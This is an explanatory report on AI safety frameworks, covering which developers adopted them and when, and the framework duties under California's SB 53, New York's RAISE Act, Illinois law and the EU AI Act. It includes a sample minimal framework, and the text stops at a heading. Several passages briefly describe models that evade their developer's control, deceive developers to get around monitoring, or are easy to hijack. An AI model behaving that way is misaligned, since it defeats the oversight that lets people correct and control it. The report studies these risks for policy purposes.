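# Legal safety-framework duties for AI developers that were late to adopt them or never did

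## Safety frameworks, and which developers had one before the law

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI explains how it will identify and test for catastrophic risks in its most capable models, and what it will do if a test gives a worrying result. These models are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The framework covers risks such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in September 2023. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since added a framework requirement to their rules for the largest developers.

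The law holds developers that had already published a detailed framework to a standard much like their own, but for those that had published a thin one or none, it sets a minimum they never chose. Judging whether that minimum has changed anything at the companies that lagged requires knowing, in part, what each had published and when.

Safety frameworks, in the sense used here, go by many names. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. California's statute uses the term "frontier AI framework".

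### From a risk to a safeguard

One risk in OpenAI's framework is that a person with basic technical training, who could not produce a known biological agent alone, might manage it with a model's help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, collects the relevant passages in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A developer can test for this risk with an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do on a relevant task with the model than without it. Anthropic ran such trials on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model and also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

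OpenAI classes a model as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The company undertakes not to release such a model until protections have sufficiently minimised the risk, and to have appropriate security controls in place during development. A higher level, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole engineering process through laboratory equipment without a human. At that level the safeguards apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

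*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, through their own tests, that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. None of the three had shown that its model was dangerous in this way, but they treated the uncertainty as sufficient reason to act.

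Not every document called a framework contains such a chain. METR counts nine elements that recur across the published frameworks, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them has the model), and conditions for halting deployment or development. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain all nine. Those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, so nothing definite triggers a safeguard. Cohere's deals mainly with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious but far from catastrophic in the sense above. METR still lists it. A company's presence on the list therefore shows that it has published a document, but gives little indication of what it has committed to do.

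### Three early documents and a promise at Seoul

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before governments and companies met in Seoul for the second international AI safety summit. These three companies, the early adopters, wrote their frameworks before any government had secured a general promise from the industry to do so.

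The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates from 21 May 2024, the summit's first day. It had sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Naver and Samsung are South Korean, Mistral is French, Cohere is Canadian, Zhipu (now Z.ai) is Chinese, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are in the United Arab Emirates. SpaceX now owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models, and has renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. Four more companies joined later: the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, the American coding start-up Magic, and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

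The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and describe the mitigations that would keep its models below them. If no mitigation could do so, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments were voluntary. The text contains no penalty for a company that breaks them and does not assign an outside body to check compliance.

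Naver and Magic published frameworks in mid-2024. Most of the others waited for the deadline. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published their first frameworks in February 2025, several of them during the week of the summit, and NVIDIA published its framework early that year. xAI's was a draft, which the company finalized in August. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled within the year, to at least twelve. METR listed the same twelve in December.

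| First framework | Developers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Early adopter |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Early adopter |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Early adopter |
| Mid-2024 | Magic, Naver | Late adopter |
| Early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI | Late adopter |
| None, though a related document exists | IBM, Samsung | Non-adopter |
| None | 01.AI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai | Non-adopter |

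A late adopter is a developer whose first framework came after the Seoul summit, and a non-adopter is a developer of advanced models that has published none. These labels refer only to timing. Naver's framework came only weeks or months after the summit. Meta and Microsoft did not publish theirs until the deadline, but both documents contain all nine of METR's common elements.

The placements of IBM and Samsung are debatable. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of the published documents, notes that IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung has published a safety framework for on-device AI. Neither document addresses catastrophic risks from a company's most capable models, and METR does not count either among the twelve, so the table lists both companies as non-adopters. Under a more generous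 reading, Samsung could be a late adopter.

The same index lists six signatories as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other fourteen signatories, twelve published a framework and two published something related. Ten of the original sixteen kept the central promise of publishing a framework.

That is the most lenient way to count, because a document only has to exist to be included. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the Seoul promises, concluded nine days after the summit opened that most of the sixteen companies had not delivered everything they had promised. It named Mistral, which had published nothing, but also Meta and xAI, which had just published documents that left out some of the promised content. By this stricter count, the voluntary system had produced many frameworks but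 much less of the substance that the signatories had agreed to put in them.

DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two leading Chinese developers, never signed the commitments, so they broke no promise by not publishing a framework. They still count as non-adopters because they build advanced models without one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers on their safety practices, found in July that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai still had no public framework.

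### What was in place when the laws arrived

Four legal regimes now bear on these companies, and their starting dates are further apart than the similarity of their contents might suggest.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers above set levels of computing power and revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims.

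New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has a similar framework duty, in December 2025. The duty begins on 1 January 2027.

Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first of the three state laws to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Parts of it take effect at the start of 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

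The European Union's rules took effect first. The AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Providers can show compliance by signing the EU Code of Practice. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories give a framework to the EU AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the rules.

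As of early December 2026, only the Californian and European framework duties are in effect. New York's is weeks away, and Illinois's is more than a year away.

The earliest legal duty anywhere began in August 2025, and all nine late adopters had published a first framework, if only a draft, by early that year. Nearly every company that now has a framework therefore had a voluntary one before the law required it, though it was often thin.

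The timing of the February 2025 frameworks fits the Seoul promise much better than it fits an expectation of new laws. The documents cluster around the opening of the French summit, which was the deadline the companies had accepted. At that date California had no framework law for them to anticipate. Its legislature had passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in the summer of 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, and a working group had yet to report. Some of the frameworks may well still owe something to the expectation of a legal duty, given that bill and the EU's AI Act, which was enacted in mid-2024.

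No company is known to have published its first framework because a statute required one. The twelve companies on METR's list in December 2025 had all published theirs before a framework duty applied to anyone. The Future of Life Institute index, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, covers five companies with frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), all of which had one before the law. The other four companies in the index still had none. Anthropic, which already had a framework, also published the first plan for complying with SB 53. It released the plan on 19 December 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported.

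This negative finding is fairly strong for the best-known developers but weaker for others. The index grades only nine companies, and a smaller firm could have published its first framework during 2026 without attracting much notice. A company could also have written its first framework for the European regulator without publishing it, because the Code of Practice has signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office.

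All five of the companies with frameworks published fuller or updated versions as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. Revision alone is weak evidence of legal pressure, though, because these documents were always subject to change. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, and three of the revisions came before California had a law. Distinguishing the changes a law caused from those a company would have made anyway requires a close comparison of the texts.

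In the opening findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already made frameworks a voluntary industry best practice, but says that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" for transparency and the protection of the public. The legislature therefore concludes that reporting has to be mandatory, standardised and objective.

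The finding names no company and cites no data, so it is better read as a statement of purpose than as a measurement. The California Legislature based its case for the law on how much the existing documents differed in quality, and hardly at all on how many developers had none. That purpose also helps explain the law's form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state bills with international rules, finds that the more demanding proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 53 largely requires other developers of comparable size to do what the early adopters were already doing. The size limit was deliberate, since the legislature said in another finding that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. As a result, some developers fall outside the framework duty, whatever safety documents they do or don't have.

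## Which developers the compute and revenue thresholds bring in

California, New York and Illinois require a developer to publish a framework only if it exceeds both a computing threshold and a revenue threshold. The developer must have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it and its affiliates must have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The EU has no revenue threshold, and its computing threshold is 10^25 operations.

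### The tests in each law

SB 53 calls general-purpose models "foundation models", and those above the computing threshold "frontier models". A company that meets the computing threshold is a "frontier developer", and one that also meets the revenue threshold is a "large frontier developer". A company meets the computing threshold as soon as it starts a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations, so it can become a frontier developer months before it has a model to release.

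California's compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards. For example, a developer might train a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, and then use another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward. The total is then 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model.

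The wording is less clear about a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the company's own computing counts. If the original developer's operations also counted, a start-up that made small changes to a very large open model would qualify. The text also doesn't specify whether to count the operations used to generate synthetic training data, which can be considerable.

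The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the definitions in California's SB 53 almost word for word. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which is a weak limit for products sold nationwide, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. A large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and paid a share of the regulator's costs. These filings will give New York's regulator a list of the companies that accept they are above both the compute and revenue thresholds, whereas SB 53 doesn't require developers to register.

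Illinois uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also defines an affiliate in the same words as the other two states. A developer that qualifies in one state will almost always qualify in all three.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, and the framework commitments in the Code of Practice apply to models in that class. California's threshold is ten times higher, as the law firm Davis Polk (2025) pointed out. In the EU, a provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose the risk, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model based on its capabilities or reach. No California official has an equivalent power over a model below the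 state's threshold, however badly it does in safety tests.

A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has some duties under SB 53. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short transparency report listing details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and must not retaliate against employees who raise serious safety concerns. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, which cosponsored the bill, described this to Fortune (2025) as "a very basic level of transparency".

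SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, and New York's penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers. In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size. But SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report.

### How much computing 10^26 operations is

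The usual estimate of training compute multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 42 trillion tokens, comes out at

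6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^26

which is just over the line.

The formula agrees well with the few figures that companies have released. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Meta published. That is above the European threshold and well below the American one.

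The word "active" matters because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, has 400 billion parameters, but only 17 billion are active. Training it on about 22 trillion tokens took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about a forty-fifth of the threshold, although its total parameter count would suggest it was close. The formula also covers only the main training run, so an outsider who relies on it will miss the later reinforcement learning that SB 53 counts.

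A second estimate starts from the hardware. If a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of NVIDIA's H100, and gets 40% of that speed in practice, the chips together perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. They would reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and would pass the European threshold in under three days.

Crossing the compute threshold would cost around $140 million, based on 29 days on 100,000 chips (about 69 million chip-hours) at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Woodside spoke of "hundreds of millions of dollars", while other estimates for mid-2024 were as low as $70 million. On any of these figures, a laboratory that has raised a billion dollars from investors could cross the threshold without having sold anything.

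### How revenue counts, and when

Under SB 53, a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, defined as any person controlling the developer, controlled by it, or under common control with it. A rich parent company therefore cannot avoid the framework duty by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. xAI is the clearest case among the late adopters. Its total includes the revenue of the social network X, which it absorbed in 2025, and now that of SpaceX, in addition to whatever Grok earns. Elon Musk's control of both xAI and SpaceX arguably made them affiliates even before SpaceX bought xAI.

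An investor without control is not an affiliate, so Microsoft's revenue does not count towards OpenAI's total, nor Amazon's towards Anthropic's. Both laboratories pass the revenue threshold on their own, so the rule matters much more for a young laboratory in which very large companies hold minority stakes. The affiliate rule combines only revenue. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' frontier models, but each becomes a frontier developer only through its own training run.

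SB 53's revenue test uses the preceding calendar year's figures. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 therefore becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027, whether it passed that mark in February or December. The law gives it no further time to write a framework.

The lag can be longer than it looks, because young companies tend to quote annualized revenue, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Suppose a developer earns $5 million in January 2026 and its monthly revenue grows by $5 million a month, reaching $60 million in December. Its annualized revenue is then $720 million, but its actual revenue for the year is only $390 million. It stays below the revenue threshold throughout 2027 and, if sales hold up, qualifies in January 2028.

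Illinois adds a delay for its audit duty. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies. The developer in this example would first qualify on that day, so its audit duty would begin at the end of March.

### Which American developers qualify

No government has published a list of large frontier developers, and most companies no longer disclose how much computing their models take. The table shows what the public evidence supports for 2026. Its revenue figures are lower bounds for 2025, the year used for the test. Lower bounds are enough because the large companies all earned far more than the $500 million threshold.

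| Developer | Training compute | 2025 revenue, with affiliates | Large frontier developer in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Above 10^26 (outside estimates) | Over $10 billion | Yes |
| xAI | Above 10^26 (outside estimates) | Over $1 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic | Undisclosed; above 10^26 (inferred) | Over $1 billion | Yes; it published a plan for complying with SB 53 |
| Google | Undisclosed; above 10^26 (inferred) | Over $100 billion | Almost certainly |
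| Meta | Llama models below 10^26 (calculated); Muse models undisclosed | Over $100 billion | Probably (inferred) |
| Microsoft | Undisclosed | Over $100 billion | Depends on its own training runs |
| Amazon | Undisclosed | Over $100 billion | Depends on its own training runs |
| NVIDIA | About 2 × 10^25 for Nemotron-4 340B, from 2024 (calculated); later runs not established | Over $100 billion | Unclear |
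| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI | Undisclosed | Below $500 million (inferred) | Probably not |

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) relied on the outside estimates for OpenAI and xAI when it wrote, in October 2025, that only a few models exceeded the threshold. It expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. More than a year later, the entries on Google and Anthropic are based mainly on that expectation and on the strength of the models they have released since. Anthropic's compliance plan is better evidence, because a company has little reason to publish one for a law it thinks does not apply to it.

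Coverage is much less certain for the nine late adopters. xAI is the only one that public estimates place above both thresholds. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA passed the revenue threshold long ago but have disclosed no training run above 10^26. Cohere, Naver and G42 have not disclosed one either. Magic, a small coding company, is very unlikely to have $500 million in sales.

Writers in 2025 disagreed widely about how many developers the law would reach. Some found no model above the compute threshold, others named OpenAI and xAI, and others expected five to eight companies. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each writer counted. A count based only on figures that developers have confirmed includes almost no one. Accepting outside estimates adds OpenAI and xAI, and including companies likely to start a large enough training run soon adds most of the well-known laboratories.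 The statute supports the broadest count because it includes runs in progress, but outsiders can seldom see what a company has started or how large it intends the run to be.

Counts also depend on when they were made. One from early 2025 covers a different set of models from one made that autumn, and the bill's revenue threshold was $100 million until September. The low counts are now out of date, but people outside the companies still can't check them.

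### Meta, and models that need less computing

The computing test can be hard to apply, as Meta's case shows. None of the Llama models for which Meta has published enough detail reaches the 10^26 threshold. The largest, Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced in 2025 but did not release, had 288 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion training tokens, which puts it at roughly 5 × 10^25, half the threshold.

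Meta has since moved to a new model family called Muse. It says the first model, Muse Spark, can match the capability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. That comparison covers only the compute needed to match Maverick, and Meta built Muse Spark to be much better than that. Meta has not disclosed the total compute used for Muse Spark, which could be above or below the threshold.

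If Meta's methods really are ten times more efficient, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations would be about as capable as one trained with nearly 10^27 using the old methods. Meta could therefore release a far stronger model than any Llama and remain under the threshold. But it may not choose to stay below it. Developers in close competition have usually used efficiency gains to build better models while also increasing total compute, and Meta has the hardware to do the same.

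The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months and warns that a fixed compute threshold will miss new models that are just as powerful as those it covers. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about four and a half years. Meta reports a tenfold gain in about a year, perhaps partly because its starting point, Maverick, was inefficient. The Carnegie Endowment raised the same concern in 2025 and noted that the latest DeepSeek models fell below the threshold, although US government testers had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models.

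SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model, and it sets no time limit. A developer that trained one model using more than 10^26 operations therefore remains a frontier developer even if all its later models are smaller, and it must keep publishing a framework as long as its revenue stays above $500 million.

The framework has to apply to the company's frontier models, and a new model below the compute threshold isn't one. The company can release such a model without a transparency report, and the act encourages but does not require it to report safety incidents involving the model. A late adopter could therefore have a framework in force that legally has to cover only its old models. The company could choose to promise in its framework to treat every advanced model the same way, and the state could perhaps enforce that promise, since a company that breaks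 its own framework violates the act.

Meta may have no earlier training run that meets the compute threshold, because no documented Llama model was large enough. Whether it qualifies depends on what it has trained since or is training now. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta updated its framework as the legal deadlines approached, which suggests that it expects to qualify or would rather not dispute whether it does.

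### From $100 million to $500 million

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes that had narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. One raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and another excluded foundation models below the computing threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

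The higher revenue threshold probably changed little for well-known developers, because those with any claim to be at the frontier were already above it or soon would be. It matters for younger companies. A developer with $200 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have needed a full framework under the earlier text, but needs only the short transparency report under the final one.

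New York made a similar change, with a larger effect. The bill that the New York State Legislature first passed defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million and had spent more than $100 million on computing in total. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

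Spending and revenue tests cover different companies. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab each raised billions of dollars before they had significant sales. Such a company could easily spend $100 million on computing, and New York's original test would then have required a safety plan from it. The revenue test does not require one until the year after the company's revenue passes the threshold, and by then it may have been training very capable models for years.

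Critics also object that a firm could deliberately stay just below a threshold. This is implausible for revenue, because a company would have to turn away customers to avoid writing a document, and errors in that document carry a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue at the threshold. Holding a training run to 9.9 × 10^25 operations would be much easier, particularly as methods improve, and outsiders could not easily distinguish it from a run that went slightly over. No company is known to have done either. Well-funded laboratories without revenue are a more serious gap, since they fall below the revenue threshold without any evasion.

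The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists several signs of size besides revenue and training compute, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, and more than $500 million a year in research spending. Investors valued both Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab at more than $10 billion in 2025. Such criteria would cover them earlier than revenue or compute thresholds would, though a company could move in and out of coverage as its valuation changed with the market.

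### California's yearly review of the definitions

Another late change to SB 53, recorded in the committee's analysis, removed a provision that let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law applied to. Under the final act, the California Department of Technology instead reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, but it can't change either threshold itself. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

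LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the expert report that preceded the bill, warned that state agencies may lack the capacity or knowledge to revise such definitions well. It suggested that predictable reviews, fixed procedures and a competent, well-resourced updater could solve this problem. California adopted the predictable reviews but left the decision with legislators, who may take a year or more to act on a recommendation, if they act at all. If efficiency does double every 16 months, most of a doubling would happen during a one-year delay.

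The review has to deal with errors in both directions. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expected cheaper computing to bring more and more developers over the 10^26 threshold, including some well behind the leaders. The Reason Foundation expected efficient models to fall below it. If both happen, the threshold would cover a mediocre model trained inefficiently and miss a dangerous one trained efficiently. Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one error but worsens the other. The European approach avoids some of this by combining a low threshold with a power to designate individual models, but it gives officials more discretion.

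Some of the criteria for the review, which the California Department of Technology reproduces on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, also make a better measure harder to adopt. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. The need to apply a definition before training favours keeping a compute threshold, because a developer knows its planned compute in advance but learns how dangerous a model is only by testing it. The present definitions do worst on outside verification, since most of the compute entries in the table above are inferences and a private company need not publish its revenue.

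The department must also align with any definition in federal law, so far as that fits the purposes of SB 53. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill in October 2026 for setting its compute threshold at 10^25. He attributed the bill to Anthropic and argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A 10^25 threshold would include Llama 3.1 405B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, both from 2024. If Congress passed such a bill, the department would have a reason to recommend the same figure.

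*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report with contributions from GovAI researchers, identifies the choice of which companies to include as one of the early design decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The choice matters because, by the report's account, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, and companies outside the thresholds have no duty to contribute any. If the most instructive cases are efficient models or laboratories without revenue, the state will learn about them late.

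The department accepted public comments only until the end of May 2026, before that summer's security incidents raised the political stakes. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, showed no filing as of August. Newsom opened a second route to changing the law on 18 September, when he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order called for advice on amendments such as placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, but it did not list the thresholds among its topics.

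The resulting recommendations go further than the order did. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes state baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. Taken literally, this would make the thresholds matter much less, but the announcement gives no figures and the legislature has not acted on it. Until it does, a late adopter's duty to publish a framework in California depends on the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue threshold of $500 million.

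## What the statutes require a first framework to contain

A developer above both of California's thresholds must write a safety framework, implement it, comply with it, and publish it "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. SB 53 lists ten subjects and requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each one. The developer must explain what it does about each subject, but mostly decides for itself how much to do. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) calls this kind of law "disclosure-driven".

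### California's ten items

| Item | Wording in the act | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | "incorporating" national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Which ones, and how closely to follow them |
| 2. Thresholds | "defining and assessing" thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Where the thresholds lie and how to test for them |
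| 3. Mitigations | "applying mitigations" based on the results of those assessments | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| 4. Review | "reviewing" assessments and the adequacy of mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally | Who reviews, and what result would stop a release |
| 5. Third parties | "using third parties" to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations | Whom to use, how often and with what access |
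| 6. Updating | "revisiting and updating" the framework, including any triggers for doing so | The triggers, and when a changed model counts as "substantially modified" |
| 7. Model weights | "cybersecurity practices to secure" unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders | Which attackers to prepare for |
| 8. Incidents | "identifying and responding to" critical safety incidents | Methods and staffing |
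| 9. Governance | "instituting internal governance practices" so that the company carries out the rest | Who is responsible |
| 10. Internal use | "assessing and managing" catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that circumvent oversight | Tests and limits on use |

None of the ten items contains a number. The only measure of harm is in the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack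 in which a hacker closely directs the model seems to fall outside the definition, however much the model helps.

Item 2 limits how high a company can set its thresholds, because they have to identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". If a company set its biological threshold at a model that designs and produces a new pathogen entirely unaided, no current model would reach it, and the safeguards in item 3 would not apply. But a model could contribute to 50 deaths with far less ability than that, so California's Attorney General could argue that the threshold doesn't meet item 2. A framework with no capability thresholds at all, such as NVIDIA's when METR surveyed it in 2025, would more clearly fail to meet it.

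Item 4 requires the company to review its test results when it decides whether to release a model, but no provision requires it to hold the model back if the results are bad. The Seoul signatories had promised to hold such models back, but a company can comply with SB 53 without making that promise.

Item 8 depends on a narrow definition too, that of a "critical safety incident". Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injury from loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

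### The shortest framework that might comply

The following outline, for an imaginary company, covers all ten items in about 300 words.

1. The company consults the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the ISO/IEC 42001 standard and other developers' frameworks, and adopts the practices it considers suitable.
2. A model crosses a threshold if it gives novices substantial help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if it completes a simulated cyberattack or violent or financial crime without human direction, or if it evades monitoring in a test. Company staff run a fixed set of tests for each threshold before release.
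3. If a model crosses a threshold, the company trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and restricts the tools it can use. Staff then repeat the tests with these safeguards in place.
4. The chief technology officer reviews the results and the adequacy of the safeguards before the company releases a model or gives more than 100 employees access to it.
5. The company considers outside testing for each new model and commissions it where the chief technology officer judges it useful.
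6. The company reviews this document every January and after any critical safety incident. It treats a model as substantially modified if further training takes the model across a threshold.
7. The company encrypts unreleased model weights, limits access to named employees and logs every transfer.
8. A security team checks usage logs and user reports for critical safety incidents. It can suspend a model at once, and it reports incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk.
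9. The chief technology officer is responsible for carrying out this document and reports on it to the board every year.
10. Staff run the tests in item 2 before extensive internal use. The company logs what the model does inside its systems, and an employee investigates any attempt to get round the logging.

Standards, review, third parties, weight security and governance take one sentence each. (NIST is the US government's standards institute, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI.) The other five requirements need more. The framework has to set thresholds for three different dangers and explain how the company tests for each. Mitigations have to follow from the test results, and updating involves two separate questions. The framework also has to explain how the company finds incidents and responds to them. Internal use needs separate treatment because a model working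 inside the company may have access to code and computers that no customer's copy can reach.

Item 5 is the most doubtful, because "using third parties" could mean that the company must use some. But SB 53 separately requires a large frontier developer to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing each new model. That wording allows for no third-party involvement, so the outline's noncommittal sentence is probably enough.

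It is unclear whether the whole document would survive a challenge. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a court might well decide that a promise to run "a fixed set of tests" is too vague to be a protocol. The act also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the California Legislature had found some developers' existing reporting insufficient. In the company's favor, the act sets no minimum level of detail, and no state agency can write rules about what a framework must contain. The outline probably complies with the act's wording, but a cautious lawyer would want at least the tests in item 2 spelled out.

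A company well behind the leaders could spend less on those tests and keep them just as specific. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier, starts with low-cost preliminary evaluations and sets separate thresholds for general capability, early signs of hazard, and hazardous capabilities. SB 53 allows this approach, since item 2 permits "multiple-tiered thresholds". A late adopter could run an inexpensive general test on every model and run trials with human novices only on models that do well.

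### The rules that make it binding

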